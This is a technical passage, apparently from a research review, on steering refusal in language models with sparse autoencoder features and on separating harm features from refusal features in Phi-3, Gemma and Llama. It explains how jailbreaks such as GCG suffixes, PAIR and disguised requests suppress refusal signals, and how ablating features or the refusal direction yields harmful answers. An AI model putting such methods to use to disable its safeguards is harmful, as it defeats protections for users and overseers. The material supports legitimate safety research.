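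Accuracy fell in every MMLU subject, including ones with no obvious link to harm. With the feature clamped at 12, accuracy fell from 89% to 41% in marketing and from 77% to 39% in astronomy. Reconstruction error can't explain these drops. When the team ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations without changing any feature, MMLU accuracy was 66.5% and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly.

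The other important control was Feature 216, which is unrelated to safety and makes the model talk about Western philosophy. It was also active in the Molotov refusal. With it amplified, Phi-3 Mini responded to a question about ending a mobile subscription by discussing Kant, and credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Amplifying this feature could damage benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature, which suggests that the damage comes from the intervention itself rather than from making the model safer. Similarly, Anthropic's bias-steering study found that strong steering with features for social and political topics lowered accuracy.

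A single philosophy feature is a limited control because features differ in how much they damage performance. With both clamped to 12, Feature 20528 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points and Feature 22373 lowered it by 47. A set of random features, each changing the activations by the same amount, would show how much damage to expect from any intervention of that size.

O'Brien and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. Clamping probably contributes because it acts on every token, including those in a maths problem, where the feature would normally be weak or inactive. The team also tried multiplying the feature's existing value instead, so that the change would be largest where the feature was already active. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 22% to 33% and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Multiplying by 250 raised those refusals to 56%, but MMLU accuracy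 fell to 44%. Ordinary exam questions apparently activate the feature slightly, and a large enough multiplier makes that small value disruptive.

### What the team means by "mediates"

O'Brien and colleagues say that Feature 22373 "mediates" refusal, but they define the word loosely. For them, a feature mediates a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour, even if the feature doesn't represent a single concept or other features mediate the same behaviour. They are therefore claiming that intervening on the feature is sufficient to change refusal. Mediation in the stricter sense would mean that harmful prompts lead to refusal through the feature.

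The loose definition arguably covers the philosophy feature too, since intervening on it changes how often the model refuses, even though nobody would call it a refusal feature. In the search over 52 features, clamping it at 12 cut refusals of harmful prompts from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 30%. Some of those extra refusals may have been philosophical digressions that the judge model classified as refusals.

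The team did not ablate Feature 22373, so their results don't show how many of Phi-3 Mini's ordinary refusals depend on it. One of their experiments comes closer to testing mediation. It used GCG, an attack that adds a nonsense string to a harmful request, with the string chosen by an algorithm to make the model begin its reply with "Sure". Arditi and colleagues had found that such a string suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. If these strings work by suppressing refusal features, then keeping those features strongly active should make the attack fail.

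Steering mostly stopped the adversarial strings from working. With Features 22373 and 20528 both clamped at 4, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points and GSM8K accuracy did not fall. With both at 6, the attack succeeded 3% of the time. The team did not report whether the strings had lowered these two features, which a full test of mediation would require. They also generated the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could optimise against the steered one might do better. A low clamp gave much less protection against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in plausible language. PAIR succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 87% with Feature 22373 clamped at 4. Its success rate fell to 10% only at 12, a setting that severely reduces benchmark scores.

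### The same method on Llama 3.1

The team repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a somewhat larger model from Meta, and again found that more refusals came with lower accuracy. In their main example, they clamped a feature at 2.5. The refusal rate rose from 60% to 80% on harmful Wild Guard prompts and from 3% to 12% on harmless ones, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. The main text lists a 60.65% refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions, but this seems to be the GSM8K score copied into the wrong column. The appendix lists 8%, the same as without steering.

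The trade-off was milder than in Phi-3 Mini, especially at lower clamp values. Clamping the same Llama feature at 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13 points and refusals of harmless ones by 4, while MMLU accuracy fell by 2 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 7%. MMLU accuracy was still 53%, so testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the harm.

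### Choosing features by contrast

A single refusal is a narrow basis for choosing features. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for Llama-3 8B. In simplified form, their score is

$$\mathrm{score}_f = \frac{|\Delta_f|}{\max_j |\Delta_j|} + 0.5\,(1 - v_f),$$

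where $\Delta_f$ is the difference in feature $f$'s activation between harmful and harmless prompts, and $v_f$ is how much that difference varies across pairs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score favours features that respond to harmful prompts strongly and consistently, or to harmless ones.

The top feature, 35831, activates more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Bhargav and Zhu suppressed it and report an 18.9% gain on AirBench, a safety benchmark, at a steering strength of −2, and an 11.1% gain on AlpacaEval, which measures how helpful answers are, at a strength of 4. They conclude that well-chosen features can overcome the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but the two gains come from different settings of the model. Two other features did show the trade-off. Suppressing one of them at full strength raised the safety score by 10% and cut helpfulness by 26%.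 Bhargav and Zhu chose a fourth feature as a control because it responded equally to harmful and harmless prompts, but they give no results for it.

It is also unclear why suppressing a feature that responds to harmful prompts would make the model refuse more of them. If the model used the feature to recognise harm, suppressing it should make the model refuse fewer. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the feature may respond to some other difference between them, such as style. Bhargav and Zhu acknowledge that they did not compare their method with other ways of steering.

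### Choosing features by their effect

In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues aimed to reduce over-refusal and chose features by their effect on the output. They added individual features' decoder directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. Features that caused many harmful answers tended to be about symbols, emoji or non-English characters. Features that triggered refusals were about politics, blame and other sensitive topics. The group that kept both rates low contained features related to sentence structure.

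Deng and colleagues found that steering with one feature for sentence structure reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability. They also report that it beat earlier methods based on dense directions, which use the whole activation vector. A search based on harmful prompts could easily miss such a feature. This result is more encouraging than the one for Phi-3 Mini, though the goal was different. Making a model less likely to refuse harmless questions may take less steering than making it refuse disguised harmful ones.

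### SAE steering against simpler methods

Neither the Phi-3 study nor Bhargav and Zhu compared SAE steering with a broad range of alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did so for ordinary concepts, such as baseball. A method has to bring a given concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

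$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat "baseball" until the answer is useless. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features scored lower than even the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. The refusal direction is computed in essentially the same way.

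Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used badly chosen features. Wu and colleagues had matched features to concepts by their labels. Arad and colleagues instead measured each feature's output score. They take the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction most promotes, strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of those words. If that word has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, then

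$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}.$$

Of the two features described earlier, the one that makes the model write about hair has an output score of 0.81, and the one that only detects "primary" has a score of 0.000005. Dropping features with low output scores improved steering, but dropping the same number at random did not.

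The table gives AxBench scores at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows come from the rerun by Arad and colleagues, and the others are the original results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a common form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
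| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the original test, but some of it appeared before they selected any features. At layer 31, rerunning the test raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection then raised it to 0.470. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain the first increase. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because selection removes the concepts whose features fail the test, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. The selected features still scored about half as high as a prompt.

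A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), uses labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange forums and matched the users' tags to the features whose activity best predicted them. They discarded features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. Their features came close to LoRA's published score, though on different concepts, and still fell short of prompting. They say that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. For someone who wants the model to behave differently, that training is a good reason to use a prompt. Their method also gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, which is finding features without labelled data.

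AxBench's ranking doesn't fully hold for refusal. Amplifying the feature made Phi-3 Mini refuse far more of the harmful Wild Guard prompts than the system prompt did. Choosing a feature by its effect on output doesn't by itself prevent damage. O'Brien and colleagues took features active in a refusal and kept the one that most increased refusals when amplified, but amplifying it still damaged the model. They didn't measure lost accuracy in their search and gave little weight to over-refusal. Feature 20528 did better on both at the same clamp value, so a search that accounted for both might have found a better compromise.

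### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

To limit the damage another way, O'Brien and colleagues ran a separate classifier first and clamped Feature 22373 at 12 only if the classifier judged the prompt harmful. This kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and avoided most of the damage. Phi-3 Mini refused 86% of harmful Wild Guard prompts and 9% of harmless ones. Its MMLU accuracy was 66%, close to its accuracy without clamping, and its GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher than without clamping.

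Much of this result depended on the classifier, however. A developer who has one could return a fixed refusal to every prompt it flags, and the team did not compare steering with that option. As the team suggests, steering might be more useful for borderline prompts, because a steered model can still answer them. The classifier is also a weak point, because a jailbreak it misses does not trigger steering.

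Later work combines this selectivity with changes to more than one feature. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, argue that standard SAEs treat features as independent, while refusal seems to depend on patterns spread across many of them. They train an SAE whose decoder directions take account of which neurons tend to be active together, then steer with a set of directions that a two-stage gate switches on when needed. They report better selective refusal, meaning the model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the easier goal of making Qwen3 models refuse every request, harmful or not. It counts any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a high score would show control over refusal but not that the model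 had become safer.

*REINS* (2026) compares several ways of steering refusal with SAE features. For one baseline, CorrSteer, it uses a variant that edits more than one feature, on the grounds that a single edit is too small for a refusal signal spread across layers. The Phi-3 Mini results show that one feature can be enough if the clamp is high, but the side effects are severe. They can also be severe with more features. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped Features 22373 and 20528 together at 12, the model refused 90% of harmless Wild Guard prompts and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 8%. At a clamp of 4, the same pair stopped most GCG attacks with little loss of accuracy, so the strength of the clamp matters at least as much as the number of features.

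## Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1: separating features for harm from features for refusal

O'Brien and colleagues tested 52 features of Phi-3 Mini by running the model on 250 prompts for each. Testing every feature of a large SAE this way would take far too long. Yeo and colleagues used attribution to shortlist features in the chat models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then divided them into features that detect harm and features that cause refusal. When they suppressed the harm features, the refusal features became much less active, as one would expect if harm features trigger refusal features. But the way they chose the features may explain part of this result.

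### Estimating an ablation without running it

Attribution estimates how ablating a feature would affect a particular answer. Let $L$ be the answer's log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a less likely answer has a higher loss. Let $f$ be the feature's activation on one token and $\bar f$ its average over many prompts. Resetting the feature to its average changes the loss by

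$$\Delta L = L(\bar f) - L(f).$$

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with two million features, so they estimate the change from the slope of the loss. If $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $f$, a straight line through the current point gives $L(\bar f) \approx L(f) + g\,(\bar f - f)$, and therefore

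$$\Delta L \approx -\,g\,(f - \bar f).$$

The right-hand side is the attribution. A positive value means that ablation would make the answer less likely, so the feature was supporting it.

The estimate takes little compute because a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, gives the slope of the loss with respect to the whole activation vector $a$. The gradient for a feature with decoder direction $d$ is then $\nabla_a L \cdot d$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also simplify by replacing the encoder's value for $f$ with $a \cdot d$, the extent of the activation along the decoder direction. Attribution then estimates the effect of ablating a direction, so a feature's score includes whatever other features contribute along that direction.

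As an invented example, suppose the probability of a refusal depends on one feature's value $f$ as $p = 1/(1+e^{3-f})$, and the feature's average is 2. The gradient of the refusal's log-loss is then $-(1-p)$. On a borderline prompt where the feature is at 3, the probability of refusal is 50% and the gradient is −0.5, so the attribution is $0.5 \times (3-2) = 0.5$. Actually resetting the feature to 2 would raise the loss by 0.62, so the estimate is fairly close.

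On a plainly harmful prompt, the feature is at 10 and the model is almost certain to refuse. The curve has levelled off there, so small changes in the feature barely affect the probability of refusal. The gradient is about −0.0009 and the attribution is 0.007, even though resetting the feature would again cut that probability to 27%.

| Invented data | Borderline prompt | Plainly harmful prompt |
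|---|---|---|
| Feature activation (average 2) | 3 | 10 |
| Probability of refusal | 50% | 99.9% |
| Probability after ablation | 27% | 27% |
| True rise in log-loss | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Estimate from one gradient | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Estimate from ten gradients | 0.63 | 1.61 |

The single gradient is 180 times too small on the prompt where the feature matters more. This is a problem for studying refusal, because the method is most likely to miss the responsible features when the refusal is clearest.

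The last row uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to deal with this problem. Instead of taking the gradient only at the current activation, it averages the gradients at points along the path from the baseline $\bar f$ to $f$:

$$\Delta L \approx -(f-\bar f)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g\!\left(\bar f + \tfrac{k}{N}(f-\bar f)\right).$$

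Some of these points lie on the steep part of the curve, so the estimate is no longer near zero. With ten points it is 23% too high on the plainly harmful prompt, and with more points it would approach the true value.

When many features move along the path together, their attributions add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But a feature's attribution may not equal the effect of ablating that feature alone. In one of their examples, the output is the smaller of two numbers, which start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path. Yet resetting only the second to 0 would also bring the output down to 0. Similarly, if a refusal needed two features at once, integrated gradients could attribute it to only one of them, even though ablating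 either would prevent it.

### What could change an answer and what did

A gradient shows how a small change in a feature would affect the answer, even if the feature is inactive. Attribution also depends on how active the feature is. For example, a feature with a gradient of −2 whose activation equals its average has an attribution of zero, although strengthening it slightly would make the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for finding features to steer with, and attribution for finding the features that caused a given answer. They add that the answer should be one the model itself produced, and they refine the method by comparing attributions for good and bad answers to the same prompt.

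"Did" still depends on the baseline. Ablating to the average asks what the feature contributed compared with ordinary text. Many studies instead use activation patching from a prompt that does not produce the behaviour, or estimate its effect:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\mathrm{other}} - a)\cdot \nabla_a m,$$

where $a_{\mathrm{other}}$ is the activation on that prompt and $m$ is some measure of the output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, named this estimate and described it as a way to generate hypotheses. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component. For a test of every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000-fold.

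The estimate's accuracy varies widely. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared it with real patching for connections inside a small model completing Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. They were still good at identifying the parts of the model that earlier studies had found to matter for a task, which is closer to what a shortlist is for.

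Missed features are a bigger worry than false alarms, because researchers can catch false alarms by actually patching the top candidates. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend this check in *AtP* and describe two ways the estimate misses real causes. One is the levelled-off response in the example above, which they found mostly in attention. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. For example, a component might raise the output by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.8 indirectly, for a true effect of 0.2. If the estimate puts the indirect effect at −1.0, the component appears to do nothing.

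SAE features seem to suit the method fairly well. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied it to the features of a very small model, Pythia-70M, and treated each SAE's reconstruction error as one more component. The single-gradient estimate was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. They tested it on grammatical agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "the teacher", where the behaviour is the choice of a single word.

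### Why the first word is a poor measure of refusal

Yeo and colleagues adopted the ten-step version, but refusal is not determined by a single word. The usual setup would compare a request such as "List the steps required to build a bomb" with the same request about a cake. The model begins its answer to the bomb request with "I", as in "I am sorry", and its answer to the cake request with "Here". The measure $m$ is the difference between the probabilities of these two words.

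Anything that makes a reply more likely to open with "Here" affects this measure, even if it is unrelated to safety. When Yeo and colleagues applied attribution to all features, many of the top ones in Gemma were about creativity or programming syntax, and suppressing them had little effect on refusal.

They therefore first narrowed the search to the features in each layer whose decoder directions were most similar to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, then ranked these by attribution. They searched layer by layer to keep early features that might affect refusal indirectly. For the comparison run, they used the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed from the model's activations, which avoided the need for a second prompt of about the same length.

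To check the shortlists, the researchers suppressed the chosen features and measured how often the model gave harmful answers on three standard sets of requests. The combined search found more effective features than attribution alone in both models. Selecting features by similarity to the refusal direction alone was enough in Llama but not in Gemma. On harmless prompts, where refusal features are barely active, increasing the chosen features' activation made both models refuse. The shortlists thus passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency, at least for sets of features.

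The choice of judge mattered. A model whose activations have been disturbed too much may repeat one word endlessly or give harmless advice about another subject. A search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" counts both answers as compliance. Yeo and colleagues found that Llama Guard, the classifier Arditi and colleagues had used as a second check, could also misjudge such answers, and they chose a stricter classifier.

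Suppressing the features had modest side effects in Gemma, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 62.2% to 60.1%, slightly less than removing the refusal direction did. Suppressing features chosen only because they were more active on harmful prompts lowered it to 23.2%. In Llama, removing the refusal direction did less damage than suppressing the features. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 81.7% to 81.1% with the direction removed and to 77.6% with the features suppressed. Yeo and colleagues regard the direction as an upper bound on what sets of features can achieve. The SAE therefore offered no clear advantage over the refusal direction for controlling refusal, and its value lies in what can be learned from the individual features.

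### Two groups, defined by overlap

Yeo and colleagues next repeated the search separately for seven of the dataset's eleven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. They chose the categories that the models refused more than 80% of the time. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on the shortlist for every category. Yeo and colleagues called these shared features "refusal" and the rest "harm".

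The reasoning is that requests about fraud and violence have different subjects but end in the same kind of answer, so the features they share are more likely to concern the answer than the subject. Consistent with this, suppressing the shared features weakened refusal more than suppressing category-specific ones, even in the category from which the specific ones came.

Where the features fire is also consistent with this distinction. Harm features tend to fire on words in the request that suggest harm, such as "overdosing" for a feature representing risky behaviour, while refusal features are most active on the template tokens after the request.

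But the names describe overlap between lists, and the features' labels do not always match them. Some of Llama's refusal features have labels that seem appropriate, about safety and suitability, but one is labelled as being about violence and the consequences of conflict, and another about advertising. Yeo and colleagues reasonably put more weight on interventions than on labels. Still, a feature for violence would count as "refusal" under their rule if it mattered in all seven categories.

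The boundary also depends on the number of categories. Some features, for concepts such as violence, legal terms and consequences, appeared in several categories but not all, and so ended up in the harm group. Yeo and colleagues wonder whether these are intermediate steps, with harm features leading to features for legality, then consequences, and then refusal. If so, sorting features into two groups divides a longer sequence at an arbitrary point. Other features may be shared simply because they respond to the template tokens, which every prompt contains.

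### Does harm act through refusal?

To find out whether harm features drive refusal features, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template tokens. If $A$ is the refusal features' normal activity and $A'$ their activity during the intervention, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

They also measured the drop in the probability of "I" as the first word. As a control, they suppressed random sets containing 100 times as many features. The figures are averages over the seven categories.

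| Features suppressed | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2, random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1, harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In both models, suppressing the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity. Suppressing random features had almost no effect in Gemma, but in Llama it had more than a third of the effect of suppressing the harm features, so a good part of the 0.51 may reflect a general sensitivity to disturbance. Yeo and colleagues also saw Llama react more strongly to interventions in other tests.

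The control is less strict than the size of the random sets suggests. The intervention changes only active features, and even a random set 100 times larger may contain few of them. Attribution, by contrast, selected the harm features partly because they were active on these prompts. Random features matched for activity would have been a fairer comparison.

A more serious problem is that the harm features are aligned with the refusal direction. The search kept only features that resembled this direction, and the harm features resemble it nearly as much as the refusal features do, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23. Suppressing an early feature that points partly along the refusal direction removes some of that direction from the residual stream. This could weaken refusal features in later layers even if the suppressed feature had nothing to do with harm. Random features mostly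 lack this alignment, so they do not control for the effect. A better control would use features equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

Even a clear result would show only that harm features affect refusal features. Mediation also requires that harm features affect the answer through refusal features. The earlier comparison of the two groups comes close to testing this, because Yeo and colleagues held the shared features at their normal values while they suppressed the category-specific ones. In Llama, suppressing the specific features then did little to weaken refusal. This would be expected if harm features act mainly through refusal features, since holding the refusal features fixed should block the effect of the harm features.

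In Gemma, suppressing the specific features had more effect even with the shared ones held fixed, so some of their influence probably does not pass through the shared features. The table is consistent with this, since a similar loss of refusal-feature activity came with a much larger drop in the probability of "I" in Gemma than in Llama. Yeo and colleagues also suspect that some of Gemma's harm features act on refusal directly, because they are active on the template tokens. One experiment measured harmful answers and the other measured the probability of a single word, so the comparison is only suggestive.

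### What jailbreaks do to the two groups

Jailbreaks provide evidence that doesn't depend on editing the model's activations. Yeo and colleagues collected harmful requests that were disguised in harmless-looking language and that the models had answered, then used another model to rewrite them in plain terms. They kept the pairs in which the model answered the disguised version but refused the plain one. Refusal features were 73% less active on the disguised version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. For disguised requests that the models had refused, the differences were only 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

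Since Yeo and colleagues selected the successful pairs by whether the model refused, any feature that tracks refusal would show such a gap. The harm features are more informative because they fell by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama on successful jailbreaks. Llama apparently still represented most of the harm in requests that it answered, which would be hard to explain if harm and refusal were the same signal. In Gemma the disguise weakened both signals, perhaps because its harm features depend on particular words that the disguise replaced.

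Attacks that leave the request intact and add a misleading suffix also reduced refusal-feature activity, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, suppressing the harm features made little further difference once the suffix was in place. The suffix and the loss of the harm features may weaken refusal by the same route, or there may have been little refusal activity left to remove. Neither experiment restored the refusal features to see whether the model would refuse again. Yeo and colleagues also used these features to train a classifier, which recognised disguised requests better than one trained on whole activations.

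### How far the result depends on the search

Yeo and colleagues selected features and measured their effects on the same prompts, and in the main tests each prompt had its own shortlist. They say they aimed to understand refusal on those prompts, not to find features that generalise. The tests therefore show that a few dozen features or fewer can account for much of a given refusal, but the same features may have less effect on new requests. Other results offer some reassurance, since more than 60% of the refusal features from the seven categories were found again in a new search for the jailbreak experiments, and features from one category could be tested on another.

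Dependence on the refusal direction is harder to avoid, because the method uses it both to filter candidate features and as the reference for attribution. The search therefore cannot find a refusal mechanism unrelated to this direction. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as the direction, and may not work for requests that the models refuse most strongly. Suppressing the selected features had the least effect on refusals of child abuse and adult content. A short list of features can also miss backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which some refusal features stayed dormant until researchers suppressed others upstream.

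The SAEs were trained on the base models, which had not yet had chat training and so were unlikely to have developed many features for refusal. Yeo and colleagues checked this in Gemma by training five of the SAEs further on chat data. The SAEs' overall accuracy barely changed, but the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and their reconstruction of it rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The share of the reconstruction's squared length that points in other directions therefore fell from about a quarter to 4%. The original SAEs were fairly accurate on average but noticeably worse on the refusal direction, the one this study most needed, so some refusal features may be missing from the shortlists.

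### Working backwards from the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, also started from the refusal direction but did not require earlier features to resemble it. They measured how strongly Gemma 2 2B's layer 15 activation at the last prompt token pointed along this direction. They then computed the gradient of this measure with respect to the layer 5 activations and looked for features whose decoder directions matched the gradient. Because the measure uses an activation inside the model, the method does not depend on the first word of the answer.

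They tried it on three harmless prompts written to be close to the boundary of refusal. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. Gemma answers all three. The top features for the hugging prompt included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The features with the most negative gradients, which should push the model away from refusal, were for social gestures, farewells and greetings.

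Strengthening one of the top features at the prompt's tokens made Gemma refuse and give reasons that matched the feature. With a feature for infectious disease, it declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". With a feature for scams, it responded to the question about payment by refusing to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features changed the refusal measure less. Lee and colleagues did not steer the model while it was writing, so the features must have affected the answer by changing how the model processed the prompt.

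This is direct evidence that early features for harmful subjects can raise activation along the refusal direction and produce a refusal, which supports the first link in Yeo and colleagues' proposed chain. It does not show that such features cause ordinary refusals. The method uses gradients, so it finds features that could push the model into refusing, and the sexual content feature need not have been active on the hugging prompt. Lee and colleagues did not use prompts that Gemma already refuses, because they suspected that the refusal measure would have levelled off there, leaving little gradient. This is the same problem as in the example of the plainly harmful prompt, and it limits the method to cases where refusal is in doubt.

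The reasons a model gives for refusing are weaker evidence than they may seem. A reader of the post commented that models appear to decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. Strengthening the refusal direction, which is not tied to a particular subject, also produced reasons that suited the prompt. Gemma warned about consent in the hugging case and about fraud or extortion in the payment case. Stronger evidence is that "how to scam people" replaced the user's question, which did not happen with the refusal direction alone. The study covers only three prompts and one layer, which Lee and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

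### Evidence from outside SAEs

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) separates harm from refusal using ordinary directions rather than SAE features. Steering models along the harmfulness direction led them to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. In a summary of the work, Zhao and colleagues add that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it, which is one way over-refusal could arise. Researchers can therefore draw the distinction without an SAE, though SAE features may show which kind of harm the model has detected.

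*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model that handles English and several Indian languages. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests differ most at layer 9, in the middle of the model. The change that accompanies refusal grows until the late layers and is almost at right angles to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The study uses this to explain how the model can recognise harm about equally well in different languages but refuse unevenly. Two unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space would also be nearly at right angles, so the low similarity shows only that the two signals have little in common.

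If Gemma and Llama are organised in the same way, the search by Yeo and colleagues would have missed much of what those models represent about harm, because it kept only features close to the refusal direction. Their harm group would consist of the harm features most similar to refusal. The causal evidence is also mixed. In the multilingual study, adding the harm direction at a middle layer had an effect that faded before the output, so strengthening the general harm signal at one point was not enough to make that model refuse. Lee and colleagues did cause refusal in Gemma by strengthening more specific features.

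Some developers already base safety training on this separation. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins its answer, and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions in both the prompt and the response. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability. The coupling is meant to make a model less likely to answer a request it has recognised as harmful, as Llama seems to have done with the disguised requests.

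## Eleven kinds of refusal: shared features and specific ones

Yeo and colleagues called a feature a refusal feature if it mattered for all seven of their categories of harmful request. Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as transcribing a recording they cannot hear or answering a question that lacks necessary details. A feature for refusing in general should be involved in those cases too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute compared eleven sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. They found a different direction for each set, but adding any of them strongly enough made the model refuse nearly everything. They attribute this to a core of features shared by all refusals and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds.

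### The prompt sets

| Reason for declining | Prompt sets (source) |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General harmful requests (WildGuardMix); hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice (SorryBench); safety concerns (CoCoNot) |
| Missing capability | Unsupported tasks, such as drawing or transcribing audio; requests that treat the model as a person (both CoCoNot) |
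| Unclear request | Incomplete requests; indeterminate requests (both CoCoNot) |
| Over-refusal | XSTest |

Joad and colleagues describe the last set as harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, but their appendix pairs XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts with its 250 harmless ones. If the appendix is right, the resulting direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

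A direction for over-refusal itself would be computed by comparing harmless prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers. Joad and colleagues did this as a side check in Gemma 2 9B, and the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the harmful-refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a higher similarity, 0.41, in Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts asked for harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas, and the over-refusal direction changed from task to task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusal. Both results suggest that over-refusal is not just a weaker form of the harmful-refusal signal.

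### How different the directions are

For each set, Joad and colleagues calculated a direction as Arditi and colleagues did, by taking the difference between two averages at the template token just before the reply. One average was over 32 prompts the model should decline and the other over 32 harmless ones. Repeating this with other prompts from the same set gave almost the same direction, with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between sets.

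The paper describes the typical similarity between the directions for two sets in Gemma as 0.4 to 0.6, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in its full table fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 lower. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes reach a similarity of 0.92. Those for incomplete requests and XSTest are almost at right angles, at −0.06. The safety directions broadly group together, as do those for missing capabilities and unclear requests.

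These middling similarities are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven sets take their harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the average activations for two kinds of declined request and $c$ is the average for the harmless pool, all measured from some common centre. If the three have equal length and are at right angles, they have nothing in common, yet

$$\cos(a-c,\;b-c)=\frac{(a-c)\cdot(b-c)}{\|a-c\|\,\|b-c\|}=\frac{\|c\|^2}{2\|c\|^2}=0.5.$$

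Two unrelated groups of prompts would thus appear to share half a direction, simply because both were compared with the same third group.

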